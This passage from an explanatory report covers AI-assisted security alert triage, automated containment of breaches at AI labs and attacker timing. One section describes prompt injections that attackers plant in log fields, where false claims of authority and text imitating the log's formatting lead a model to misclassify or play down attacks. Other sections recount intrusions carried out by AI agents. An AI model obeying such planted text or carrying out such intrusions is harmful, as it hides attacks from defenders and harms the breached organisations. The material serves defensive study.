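Multiplying the likelihood ratios overstates the odds of a breach if one harmless cause can produce all three signals. A software update, for example, might read a new credential, contact a new service and start a new container within minutes. If this happens in 1 of every 10,000 hours without a breach, the combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10,000 and the odds of a breach cannot exceed 1 to 10. The date of the last update is therefore one of the most useful facts from the first step.

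A language model normally reads the records and forms a judgement instead of calculating these odds, so it can use facts that have no known likelihood ratio. CLUE, for example, can search Anthropic's internal messages for a discussion of planned maintenance. Elastic's Attack Discovery uses language models to link alerts across machines. Elastic also lists signs that an attacker may be an AI agent, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded or following a skilled exploit with a malformed command. It recommends using these signs as context for an investigation, not as grounds for blocking.

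### Results of controlled tests

Tsegai and colleagues built a test in which each system had to find its own evidence. They replayed four days of recorded logs from a network with a staged attack and drew a fixed sample of 1,247 resulting alerts, 225 of them from the attack. Each system started with one alert, searched the logs, and either dismissed the alert or escalated it to an analyst. All the systems used GPT-4.1. The last row shows AIDA, which the researchers designed after studying the other five. The counts are calculated from the reported rates.

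| System | How it works | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | A few searches, then a verdict | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | Each result guides the next search | 116 | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Majority vote of three ReAct investigations | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | The model criticises and revises its verdict | 115 | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | The model asks itself checking questions | 158 | 69 |
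| AIDA | Separate models investigate, object and judge | 7 | 12 |

AIDA splits the work among four components. The Strategist chooses searches and commits to a verdict. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and stores the results in a record that nothing can overwrite. The Adversary sees the verdict and evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. The Judge then decides, or orders another round of searches. The components work in a fixed order, with at most three rounds and five searches per round.

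AIDA's result is less impressive than it looks because the test was narrow. Two rules that report web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in this sample and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed only five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, though writing it would require knowing in advance which alerts were attacks. The test barely covers stolen credentials or lateral movement. AIDA also did well on a second, more varied attack, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated two harmless ones.

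Another problem is that real attacks are rare among alerts. AIDA escalated 1.2% of harmless alerts, so if one alert in 1,000 were a real attack, only about 8% of its escalations would be correct.

It is also unclear how much the debate between models contributed. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone had an F1 score of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the full system, a difference that could be due to chance. The Strategist is told that a missed attack is much worse than a needless escalation, which may account for some of the improvement over the other five systems. Performance also depended heavily on the choice of model. AIDA's F1 score was 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, but 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B.

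Longer investigations remain harder. In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) simulated eight multi-stage attacks on a fictional company and collected its logs in 57 database tables. They drew a graph linking each alert to the accounts, machines and addresses involved, picked two alerts, and had a language model write a question that starts from the first and is answered by the second. The agent must query the tables to find the answer. It scores 1 for a correct answer, or 0.4 for a wrong answer that includes the finding one step before the correct one, 0.16 for the finding before that, and so on.

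On 589 test questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average reward, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.582. The averages include partial rewards, so at most 61% of answers were fully correct. The newest models in the published results date from late 2025. GPT-4.1 scored 0.338, so current models would probably miss fewer attacks than Tsegai and colleagues found.

High accuracy on small tests can be misleading. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 34 of 35 alerts correctly but missed one of the only five real attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 31 correctly, one more than a program that dismissed every alert. On a balanced set of 100 alerts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found all 50 attacks and wrongly flagged four of the 50 harmless alerts.

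The models that Tsegai and colleagues tested mostly erred by dismissing attacks, but *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that models reported many harmless activities as attacks on several tasks with raw audit logs. Some models, however, identified exfiltration with few false alarms. Whether models tend to miss attacks or raise false alarms seems to depend on the task and the instructions, so a company cannot assume that a model will err on the side of caution.

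*CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests narrower skills. Its multiple-choice questions cover published reports on attackers and reports on malware that researchers ran in an isolated environment. According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), an answer counts as correct only if it includes every right option and no wrong one. The test supplies the evidence, so a good score does not show that a model can decide what to search for.

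### Use in companies

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, summarises a ten-month field study of 45 analysts at one organisation, who mostly used GPT-4 to understand things rather than to reach verdicts. Of the 3,090 queries examined, 31% were about understanding commands, the most common subject, and 22% were about writing and editing text. The study did not measure whether analysts caught more attacks. The survey also lists HuntGPT, an assistant that cut investigation time by 37% in an analyst study, but notes that the evaluation was limited in scale.

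AI laboratories describe more extensive use. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that CLUE labels every incoming alert and gives it a confidence score before an analyst sees it. For longer investigations, one model directs others that search in parallel, completing hours of work in three to four minutes. Anthropic says the share of false alerts fell from about one in three to 7%, which means precision rose from about 67% to 93%. These figures do not show how many real attacks CLUE dismisses. Anthropic acknowledges that accuracy is harder to measure than speed and that it is still working out how often CLUE misses what analysts catch, and the reverse.

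Anthropic also estimates that 30 days of CLUE's work would have taken people 1,870 hours, or about four minutes for each of its 27,000 tool calls. The estimate assumes that analysts would have made all those calls, but in practice they would have skipped many.

At OpenAI, AI systems triage almost all initial alerts before analysts see them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. The company is connecting some detections to limited automatic responses, but people make the high-impact decisions. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes this kind of work as an addition to basic security controls. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that he advises other companies to automate triage gradually. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Cyber Defenders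 Need to Move at ‘Turbo Speed’* suggests starting with reviews of past alerts, where a mistake does no immediate harm, and moving to live triage later.

The security vendor Rapid7, which uses GPT-5.5 among other models for first triage, claims a 25% reduction in time spent chasing alerts. Anthropic's *eSentire scales elite cybersecurity expertise with Claude in Amazon Bedrock* claims 95% accuracy in matching the security firm eSentire's top analysts across 1,000 investigations. According to the journalist Laura French, Microsoft evaluates its Security Copilot assistant with *ExCyTIn-Bench*, which its researchers helped to build. Such an evaluation does not by itself show that the assistant is accurate.

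### What agreement with analysts proves

A claim of 95% agreement means little without the share of alerts that analysts escalated. If they escalated 5%, a program that dismissed everything would also agree with them 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)*

Here *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side escalates. For the program that dismisses everything, *a* and *c* are both 0.95, so *κ* is zero.

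A high kappa is good evidence that a system can reproduce a team's routine judgements, but not that those judgements are right, because the system and the analysts may miss the same attacks. Security managers and their analysts also have inherent disagreements, according to interviews cited in *REFINE* (2026). A fair comparison has to be blind, since analysts who see the model's verdict first may simply accept it.

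### Failures and remedies

Wrong dismissals often follow searches that return nothing. When ReAct found no records, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Part of this gap may be because some attacks leave fewer records to find. But an empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. In the worker example, searching the control log for the machine's name would find nothing, because the log lists the activity under the account.

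To deal with this, AIDA records failed searches separately from empty ones. Before dismissing an alert, it requires either positive evidence of a harmless cause or a sufficiently complete search. It made an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It still had one miss in the second attack, which came from a search for a web address that appeared only once in the logs. The search returned only the original alert, and the Strategist, Adversary and Judge all accepted that as enough.

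Asking a model to review its own verdicts made them less accurate overall. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong ones. AIDA's separate Judge changed 31 verdicts, all correctly. All of these were needless escalations, so the Judge reduced false alarms but did not catch any missed attacks.

Models can also invent evidence, or read too much into real evidence. Software can catch an invented record by looking it up, but overreading is harder to catch. In one case from Tsegai and colleagues, an account had logged in to its email seven times in three minutes. The Strategist classified this as an attack with a stated confidence of 0.95. The records were real, but the Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that an email program reconnecting would look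 the same. The Judge dismissed the alert. Because a model can state 0.95 confidence in a wrong verdict, its confidence score should not be used to decide whether to wake someone.

Verdicts also vary with how a company organises the investigation. The five original systems used the same model and tools. All five caught the same 32 of the 225 attack alerts and missed the same 26, while the other 167 were caught by some systems and missed by others. Anthropic regards some variation as useful, because a second investigation may find what the first one missed. That is reasonable for searching, but severity is better set from a fixed table, because otherwise the same event could wake an analyst one day and go unread the next.

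If a company combined the five systems by escalating every alert that any of them flagged, it would catch 199 of the 225 attack alerts, or 88%, but would also escalate 143 harmless ones.

AIDA takes 12.7 seconds and costs about $0.11 per alert, so 10,000 alerts a day would cost about $1,090, compared with about $160 for Direct-Prompt. Removing the Adversary cut AIDA's token use by more than half with almost no change in F1, so a company might reserve the full procedure for its most sensitive systems. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) calls even the three to five seconds that existing systems add too slow for real-time triage. That seems too strict when the alternative is hours in a queue, but a delay matters if a company waits for the verdict before blocking a transfer, because 1.6 gigabytes can leave in 12.7 seconds at one gigabit per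 second.

### Instructions planted in logs

Attackers write part of the evidence that a model examines. A log may record the web address a stranger requested or the username they tried, and either can contain a prompt injection, which is text that a model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. An attacker can include the injection in the same request as the attack.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often this works. They generated artificial logs, planted text in the malicious ones, and asked GPT-4o mini to classify them, summarise them or recommend a response. Direct orders to ignore previous instructions never changed a classification. False claims of authority and text that imitated the log's own formatting worked much better. The table shows success rates for each defence.

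| Defence | Average over all tasks and tactics | False authority, when classifying | Imitated formatting, when summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% |
| Labels mark log fields as untrusted | 17.3% | 15% | 75% |
| Labels and a keyword filter | 13.2% | 22% | 27% |
| Labels and a fixed choice of answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% |

The averages understate the danger because they include tactics that almost always failed, and an attacker would choose one that works. Each rate also has a margin of error of up to nine percentage points, so small differences between defences mean little. When attacks on summaries succeeded, the model more often left out the attack or played it down than called the event harmless outright, which was rare. Omissions and understatements are harder for a reader to notice.

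GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and newer ones may resist prompt injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The competition tested general-purpose agents, not log analysis, and let attackers see the agent's full conversation, which an intruder normally could not. Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who could make 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

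Pandey and Bhujang recommend showing the model which fields outsiders wrote and requiring it to cite specific fields when it judges an alert harmless. They would also bar it from recommending inaction without evidence that software can check. Read-only tools limit the damage if the model obeys an instruction planted in those fields. A company can also treat planted text as a warning sign, because legitimate users have little reason to put verdicts or orders to an analyst in a username.

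### Checks before relying on the system

A company should first replay known attacks through the whole system, from the first alert to the page sent to staff. If the system catches 59 independent attacks out of 59, the company can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of attacks of that kind. Some replays should include planted instructions, and others should leave out a log source to test whether the system reports the gap or dismisses the alert. They should also include real attack code, because some commercial models refuse to analyse it. Staff should run each attack several times and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change. Simulations are a poor substitute for testing the real model. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier research, and it predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time, but none succeeded against the real model.

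Analysts should audit dismissed alerts without seeing the model's verdict. A purely random audit is not enough, because wrong dismissals are rare. Suppose one alert in 1,000 is a real attack and the model wrongly dismisses 40% of attacks. Only about one dismissal in 2,500 is wrong, so a random audit of 300 dismissals has just an 11% chance of including a missed attack. Auditors should therefore concentrate on dismissals that followed searches that returned nothing, and on alerts from the weight store, the key store and other sensitive systems.

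Finally, the severity rule has to sit outside the model:

*s = max(f, m)*

Here *m* is the model's proposed severity, *f* is the minimum from the staff's table, and *s* is the severity the system uses. In the worker example, *f* is "high" because an account that converts datasets has started a privileged container. If planted text causes the model to answer "harmless", the system still pages the analyst. Before switching the rule on, the company should count how often each minimum would have applied over the past month, because analysts who get dozens of false pages a night will start to ignore them.

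## Containing a breach automatically, and how fast

Paging an analyst does not by itself stop an attack. In the example of the data-processing worker, the intruder still has the stolen token, the privileged container and an outside connection while the analyst logs in. An automated system can respond during that time, but it will sometimes disrupt harmless work.

### Six actions, from mild to drastic

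| Action | What it stops | What it breaks | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a token | New requests with that credential | Every program that shares the credential | Issue a new token |
| Block an address | Traffic to and from one destination | Legitimate services at the same address | Delete the rule |
| Isolate a machine | Uploads from it and movement to other machines | The jobs running on it | Reconnect it, after a rebuild if the intruder controlled it |
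| Freeze access to weight storage | New reads and writes of weights, whatever the credential | Server restarts, checkpoint saving, research on the model | Restore permissions one team at a time |
| Halt a training run | Tampering with the model in training, or theft through the job | Work since the last checkpoint; processors stand idle | Resume from a checkpoint that predates the breach |
| Cut a cluster off | All traffic in and out | Customer service and remote work | Reconnect in stages, after checking machines and accounts |

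Revoking a token causes little disruption but may not remove an intruder who is already connected. Some systems check a token only at login, so an open session stays open. Others accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the issuer. The company therefore has to end open sessions too. Shared credentials make revocation more disruptive, since revoking an account that forty researchers use locks out all of them.

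Blocking individual addresses can stop an intruder who depends on one server, but it does little against one who spreads requests across many addresses. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion in which the attacker sent 12 requests to a cloud key store from 11 addresses in 22 seconds. The requests went through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs at many locations. Blocking each address after its first request would have stopped at most one request, and blocking the whole service would have cut off legitimate traffic.

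Isolation normally leaves one channel open so that the security team can still examine the machine. In a training cluster, isolating one machine may stop a job that is spread across thousands.

Customers may not notice a short freeze on weight storage, because inference servers continue to answer requests until they need to restart. The freeze does not affect a copy the intruder has already moved elsewhere, so the company has to tighten its egress limit at the same time.

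Halting a training run on 10,000 processors costs $20,000 an hour, assuming $2 per processor-hour. If the run saves a checkpoint every hour, halting it also loses half an hour of work on average, worth another $10,000. Tampering that goes unnoticed for weeks costs more, because the company has to go back to a checkpoint from before the intruder arrived and repeat all the training since.

Cutting off a whole cluster can lock out the defenders too, unless they have a separate route into it. It may also fail to contain the breach. According to Elastic, the intruders at Hugging Face moved through several clusters. Cutting off one would have left them in the others.

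### Why the order matters

An intruder may hold several credentials after only a few minutes inside. In the attack Clark describes, the intruder took two cloud keys from a compromised server, used them to fetch a login key from the key store, and found a database password on the next machine. TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* reports a case from November 2025 in which an attacker gained full control of an Amazon cloud account in eight minutes and moved through 19 identities. A company with an independent 90% chance of finding each of those identities would find all 19 only about 14% of the time (0.9^19).

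An incomplete response also warns the intruder. The Russian article *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026) summarises research by the security company CrowdStrike on attacks against medical organisations in Argentina. In one attack, an AI agent changed its tactics 29 seconds after defences blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later, it had obtained five password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords) from a server that controls logins.

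Resetting every known password may not contain a breach. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes attackers who created administrator accounts that bypass password rotation. Others planted backdoors on network equipment, and these backdoors routinely survived standard clean-up and restarts. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated these cases, and Kutscher runs its consulting arm.

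The cheapest action is therefore not always the best one to take first. When the weights are at risk, a sensible sequence is:

1. Freeze the weight store and tighten the egress limit. This works against all the intruder's credentials at once, including those that nobody has found.
2. Isolate the machines known to be compromised, and copy their memory and disks.
3. Revoke, at the same moment, every credential that those machines could read, not only the ones the intruder has used. End all their sessions.
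4. Search for accounts, tokens and containers created since the breach began, and remove them.
5. Restore access in stages. Keep watching the revoked credentials, because anyone who tries one again is probably the intruder.

Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* makes a similar case for enforcing access decisions where the data is stored, so that the system refuses an unauthorised request before anyone has identified a threat. This helps less against an insider, or an intruder using the account of someone who needs the weights for their work.

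Containment can destroy evidence that investigators need. Switching a machine off erases its memory, and some malware exists only there. Deleting a compromised container also erases its local files, and cluster software may do this automatically when a program crashes. Isolating the machine but leaving it running preserves both the memory and the files. The response software should also log each of its own actions so that investigators don't mistake them for the intruder's.

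Intruders delete logs as well. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends sending logs to a central store immediately and alerting if a machine unexpectedly stops sending them. It also describes the usual 90 days of storage as too short. Intrusions that used the BRICKSTORM backdoor lasted 393 days on average before discovery, so records of how the attacker got in were often gone by then. A company that cannot show what an intruder took may have to assume and disclose the worst case.

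### When to act without a person

Let *p* be the probability that a breach is under way. If the company acts and there is no breach, it loses *C*, the cost of the disruption. If it waits for a person and the breach is real, it loses *L*, the extra damage that the intruder does during the delay. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*C* and the expected cost of waiting is *pL*. Acting is cheaper when

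*pL > (1 − p)C*

which rearranges to

*p > C / (C + L)*

With *C* at $200,000 and *L* at $20 million, the threshold is 0.2/20.2, so the company should act once the probability of a breach exceeds about 1%. The table keeps *L* at $20 million and uses invented values of *C* for five of the actions.

| Action | Cost if there is no breach | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke a token | $2,000 | 0.01% |
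| Isolate a machine | $20,000 | 0.1% |
| Freeze weight storage | $200,000 | 1% |
| Halt a training run | $1 million | 5% |
| Cut a cluster off | $5 million | 20% |

In the worker example, the three signals gave a 67% chance of an attack, which is high enough for any of these actions. If a routine software update could explain all three signals, the chance falls to about 9%, which is enough to freeze the weight store but not to cut off the cluster. The privileged container alone gave a 0.2% chance (odds of 1 to 500), which justifies revoking the token and isolating the machine.

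These thresholds assume that the action prevents the whole loss. If it succeeds only with probability *e*, the threshold becomes

*C / (C + eL)*

If an intruder has many credentials, revoking one token might work only 10% of the time, which would raise the threshold for revocation from 0.01% to 0.1%. Revocation is still worth doing at that threshold, but the company should not assume that it has contained the breach.

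### What the formula leaves out

*L* covers only the damage done while waiting, not the full value of the weights. If an analyst can respond in ten minutes and the egress limit lets little out in that time, *L* may be closer to $200,000 than to $20 million. The threshold for freezing the weight store is then 50%, and the company can let a person decide. Stricter egress limits and faster analyst responses both reduce the need for automatic action.

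The formula also needs a reliable *p*, and neither an anomaly score nor a language model's stated confidence is a probability. Suppose the software gives five alerts a day a probability of at least 1%, and each triggers a freeze that costs $200,000. That makes 1,825 freezes a year, and at least 18 of the alerts should be real if the probabilities are right. A company that has only one breach a year would spend about $365 million on false freezes to avoid a loss of $20 million. It can detect the error before the freezes begin by counting how many past alerts at each probability level were real. Researchers who lose access every day will also look for ways around the control.

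The formula also doesn't account for an attacker who wants the shutdown. Someone who learns that reading many secrets quickly freezes the weight store can trigger a freeze every hour, to extort money or to distract staff from another intrusion. The company can limit the damage by freezing one account before freezing access for everyone, and by requiring a person to approve a second general freeze within a day. It can also require at least one signal that is hard to produce from outside before a freeze begins.

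A temporary action is often better than either choice in the formula. The software could freeze the weight store for fifteen minutes, then lift the freeze unless an analyst confirms it. This lowers *C*, because a mistaken freeze lasts only fifteen minutes, and it gives the analyst time to investigate. But if nobody answers the page, the freeze ends even if an intruder is still there. For the most sensitive storage, it may be safer to extend the freeze when nobody responds.

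### Tests of autonomous response

Researchers have tried to train software to make these choices through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a score. The best-known tests are public competitions called the CAGE challenges. A defence-research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States has run them since 2021.

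The second challenge, in 2022, simulated a network of 13 machines. An attacker started on an ordinary user's machine and tried to reach and disrupt an important server. At each turn the defending program could examine a machine, remove a malicious process, restore the machine from a clean copy or set up a decoy. It lost 10 points for each turn in which the attacker disrupted the server, and 1 point each time it restored a machine. These penalties are a version of *L* and *C*, and weighing one restoration against one turn of disruption gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. A program trained with these penalties would act too rarely or too often at a company with different values of *C* and *L*.

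The winning entry, from Cardiff University, used the opening moves to identify which of the known attackers it was facing, then switched to a defender trained against that attacker. This suited the competition, but a real company does not have a short list of possible attackers. The fourth challenge, in 2024, was more realistic. It used five cooperating defenders and added ordinary users, who could set off false alerts and whose work the defenders could interrupt.

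Even so, a program that does well in these simulations may do poorly on a real network. The simulated attackers follow scripts, each action takes a fixed number of turns, and the defender chooses from a short list of actions. Real alerts can arrive late or not at all, and revoking one cloud credential can break services that nobody knew depended on it. The competitions did not simulate weight stores or training runs.

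*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) narrowed the gap by running real software on virtual machines. The researchers recorded the alerts during attacks on this copy of a network, trained a defender in a simulation based on those records, then tested it on the virtual machines. They also proved that, in their model, the best policy is to act once the estimated probability of an intrusion passes a threshold. This supports the form of the rule above, although their thresholds also account for future decisions, which the simple formula leaves out. However, the researchers built the network and chose the attacks themselves.

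Language models need no training on a particular network and can propose actions that no designer listed, but they can also propose actions that do not help. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu tried to reduce such errors in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025). They fine-tuned a small model on examples of incident response and gave it relevant threat information. The model then generated several candidate actions, predicted the consequences of each, and chose the one with the shortest expected recovery. On logs from published incidents, its recovery times were up to 22% shorter than those of larger general models. Those models are now more than a year old, and planning from recorded logs leaves out the hardest part of incident response, discovering that an action has failed or broken something else.

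IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that half of the breached organisations in its survey had deployed AI agents in threat hunting, response and containment. But none of the experiments above shows how often such agents shut down the wrong thing in a working company. A company can measure this on its own network by having the software record the actions it would have taken, without taking them, and asking staff to judge each one.

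### How fast intruders move

The main timing figures of 2026 describe different groups of victims:

- CrowdStrike (2026) covers intrusions by criminals seeking money that the company observed in 2025. Its best-known measure is breakout time, which runs from an intruder's first access to a move onto another machine.
- ReliaQuest, another security company, analysed incidents at its own customers, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) reports.
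- Mandiant's figures come from its investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. Organisations that call in outside investigators are not typical of all victims.
- IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) describes a survey of 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the survey's times for discovery and containment.

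| Source | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Average breakout time | 29 minutes (fastest 27 seconds) |
| Infosecurity Magazine, on ReliaQuest | Average breakout time | 34 minutes (fastest 4 minutes) |
| Mandiant | Median time for one criminal group to pass access to another | 22 seconds (more than 8 hours in 2022) |
| Mandiant | Median time to discovery, all cases | 14 days (11 in 2024) |
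| Mandiant | Median time to discovery, espionage | 122 days |
| SecureWorld, on IBM's survey | Average time to identify a breach, then to contain it | 183 days, then 64 days |

The two average breakout times are fairly close, although they come from different customers. A company can't count on having the average of 29 minutes, because a few slow cases can raise an average and many intruders may be much faster.

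Mandiant's figure of 22 seconds measures how soon a second group has access, not how soon that group does any damage. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in, and the second group can use them whenever it likes. Mandiant concludes that a minor malware alert deserves an urgent response.

An intruder can spread within half an hour and then stay hidden for months. Mandiant's figure of 14 days to discovery and IBM's of 183 may differ for several reasons. Mandiant reports a median and IBM an average, and a few very long cases raise an average much more than a median. The victims also differ, and IBM's numbers come from interviews rather than an investigator's reconstruction of the attack.

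Some attacks by AI agents have been faster. Eurasia Review describes an incident that Microsoft reported in November 2026, in which an agent went from searching public code for exposed credentials to extracting cloud secrets in five minutes. An Amazon decoy system recorded a complete attack by an agent that took 12 minutes and 42 seconds, according to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*. In IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'*, the security specialist David Kennedy describes agents that stole a customer's data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes, about four and a half hours before staff noticed. Nobody has independently verified his account.

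Security companies publish such cases because they are fast, and failed attacks attract less attention. Amazon also reported a campaign against East Asian universities in which some long attempts failed. Fast theft does not always involve an agent. CrowdStrike's August report (2026) describes a criminal group that stole data within five minutes of taking over an account, but does not attribute the speed to an agent. Kutscher did not regard 2025 as a year when AI directly caused breaches. This may have changed since, as CrowdStrike recorded three times as many intrusions involving agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first.

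### Why IBM's comparison does not show cause

According to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, IBM found that organisations using AI and automation extensively in security identified and contained breaches about 65 days faster than those using none, and spent about $1.93 million less on each breach. IBM attributes the difference to AI, which it calls a core control for limiting the damage to a business.

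The survey cannot support that conclusion, because the organisations chose whether to use AI. Those that did probably also had larger security teams, better logs and newer systems, any of which could explain their faster detection even if AI had no effect.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), the previous edition by the same research institute, acknowledges most of these limits. Its sample was not scientific, so margins of error do not apply. It did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did, it left some organisational characteristics out of the analysis, and it probably over-represented organisations with mature security programmes. The study also includes only organisations that had a breach, so it misses any attacks that AI tools stopped before they became breaches and could understate the tools' benefit.

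Detection and containment are worth examining separately because, in India, extensive users of AI were faster than non-users only at detection. IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026) reports that extensive users took 175 days to identify a breach and non-users took 236, but extensive users took 81 days to contain one and non-users took 75. The Indian sample is only part of the 602, so the six-day difference in containment may be chance, but the result does not support a claim that AI speeds up containment.

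ReliaQuest makes a more dramatic claim, that AI agents contain an incident in four minutes on average, compared with 16 hours by hand. This comparison has the same weakness, because software can finish the simple cases quickly and leave the difficult ones to people. The software then looks faster even if it saves no time on any given incident. A company could get better evidence by turning on automatic containment for a random half of its machines, replaying similar attacks on both halves, and comparing how long the attacks last.

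### A worked time budget

Clark describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded on May 10, 2026, with timestamps precise enough to test a response against. It began on an internet-facing server running marimo, a programming notebook with a known flaw. Clark's evidence that a language-model agent carried out the later stages is strong but not conclusive. The commands relied on guesses about the contents of an unfamiliar database, included a stray planning note in Chinese, and formatted their output for a program to read.

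| Time since first connection | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | The attacker starts searching the notebook server for credentials |
| 62 minutes 47 seconds | First use of a stolen cloud key |
| 63 minutes 8 seconds | First request for the login key in the key store |
| 66 minutes 46 seconds | First login to another server with that key |
| 68 minutes 39 seconds | Last command copying the internal database |

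Clark gives the total as under an hour, but the timestamps span almost 69 minutes. After the first use of the cloud key, the attacker needed less than six minutes.

Suppose the first use of that key raises an alert, as it could under Elastic's rule for accounts that look up their own identity. The next table compares three ways of responding. The staff's times come from the example at the start, the 13-second triage time is AIDA's average per alert, and the other values are assumptions.

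| Step | Staff only | Model triage, person approves | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record reaches the detector | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Triage | 5 hours | 13 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Approval | Included below | 10 minutes | None |
| Containment | 90 minutes | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Total | 6 hours 31 minutes | 11 minutes 43 seconds | 1 minute 43 seconds |

Only the fully automatic response finishes before the attacker reaches the database. Revoking the cloud key would still not be enough, because the attacker asked for the login key 21 seconds after first using the cloud key. The software would also have to work out which secrets the cloud key could read and block those, with a little over two minutes left before the next login. The assumption that the record arrives after one minute is also optimistic, since cloud access logs can take several minutes. With a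 five-minute delay, the automatic response would finish at 5 minutes 43 seconds, after the attacker had queried the database's table of credentials but nine seconds before the final command, which requested six tables.

An earlier alert makes more difference than removing the need for a person's approval. If the search for credentials on the notebook server had raised the alert, the company would have had 62 minutes before the attacker used the first stolen key. The response that waits for approval would have finished about 50 minutes before that happened. This margin is unreliable because other attackers may not pause for an hour.

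Weights take longer to steal. With egress limited to one gigabit per second, an intruder could copy only about 9% of a terabyte in 11 minutes 43 seconds. That gives a person time to approve a drastic action such as halting a training run, provided that the alert comes when the copying starts and the egress limit holds. Keys and passwords are small enough to be copied out in a second. This is a reason to automate the milder actions, especially revocation and isolation, and to have people approve the ones that stop research or customer service.

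A time budget also shows which step to improve. CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule sets targets of one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to contain it, which would be too slow for the attack on the database. *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* reports a case from September 2026 at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group that warns organisations about security flaws. Attackers got into its ticket system through two previously unknown flaws, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. Staff detected the intrusion in 19 minutes, took another 19 hours to prepare a first response, and needed nine more hours to contain it. Detection took about 1% of the total time, so a faster detector would have barely shortened it.

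### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The most damaging failure of a defensive tool so far happened on July 19, 2024, when CrowdStrike sent a faulty file of detection settings to its Falcon software on Windows machines around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. The failure did not involve an intruder or a containment decision.

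Falcon runs deep inside the operating system, with the highest privileges, so that it can see and stop attacks early. A fault at that level crashes the whole machine instead of one program. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, published the following month, the new settings referred to 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had not covered the twenty-first value, and a second fault let the settings file pass an automatic check.

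CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing at startup before they could download the correction, and staff had to repair large numbers of them by hand. Customers could delay new versions of the software but not these settings files, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases and gave customers more control over them.

Automated containment carries the same risk, because it needs authority over many machines and one error can affect them all. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly isolated in a given month. It should expect to lose the use of about ten, which is a nuisance. If a bad rule instead has a 0.1% chance of isolating all 10,000 at once, the expected number is still ten, but the company would lose the use of every machine if that happened. The threshold formula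 treats the two cases alike if *C* is the average cost per machine.

Staff can catch some bad response rules by releasing each new rule in stages, first on a few unimportant machines, then on a tenth of the cluster, and then everywhere. A cap on automatic actions limits the damage from any they miss. For example, the software might isolate at most 2% of a cluster in an hour without a person's approval. Staff also need a way to reverse the software's actions that does not depend on the machines it has isolated, and an off switch that the software cannot control.

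An intruder who controls more than 2% of the machines will still control some of them after the automatic response reaches its cap. The software should then page a person at once and keep the weight store frozen, because the freeze protects the weights no matter how many machines the intruder controls.

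## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 as a test of AI detection

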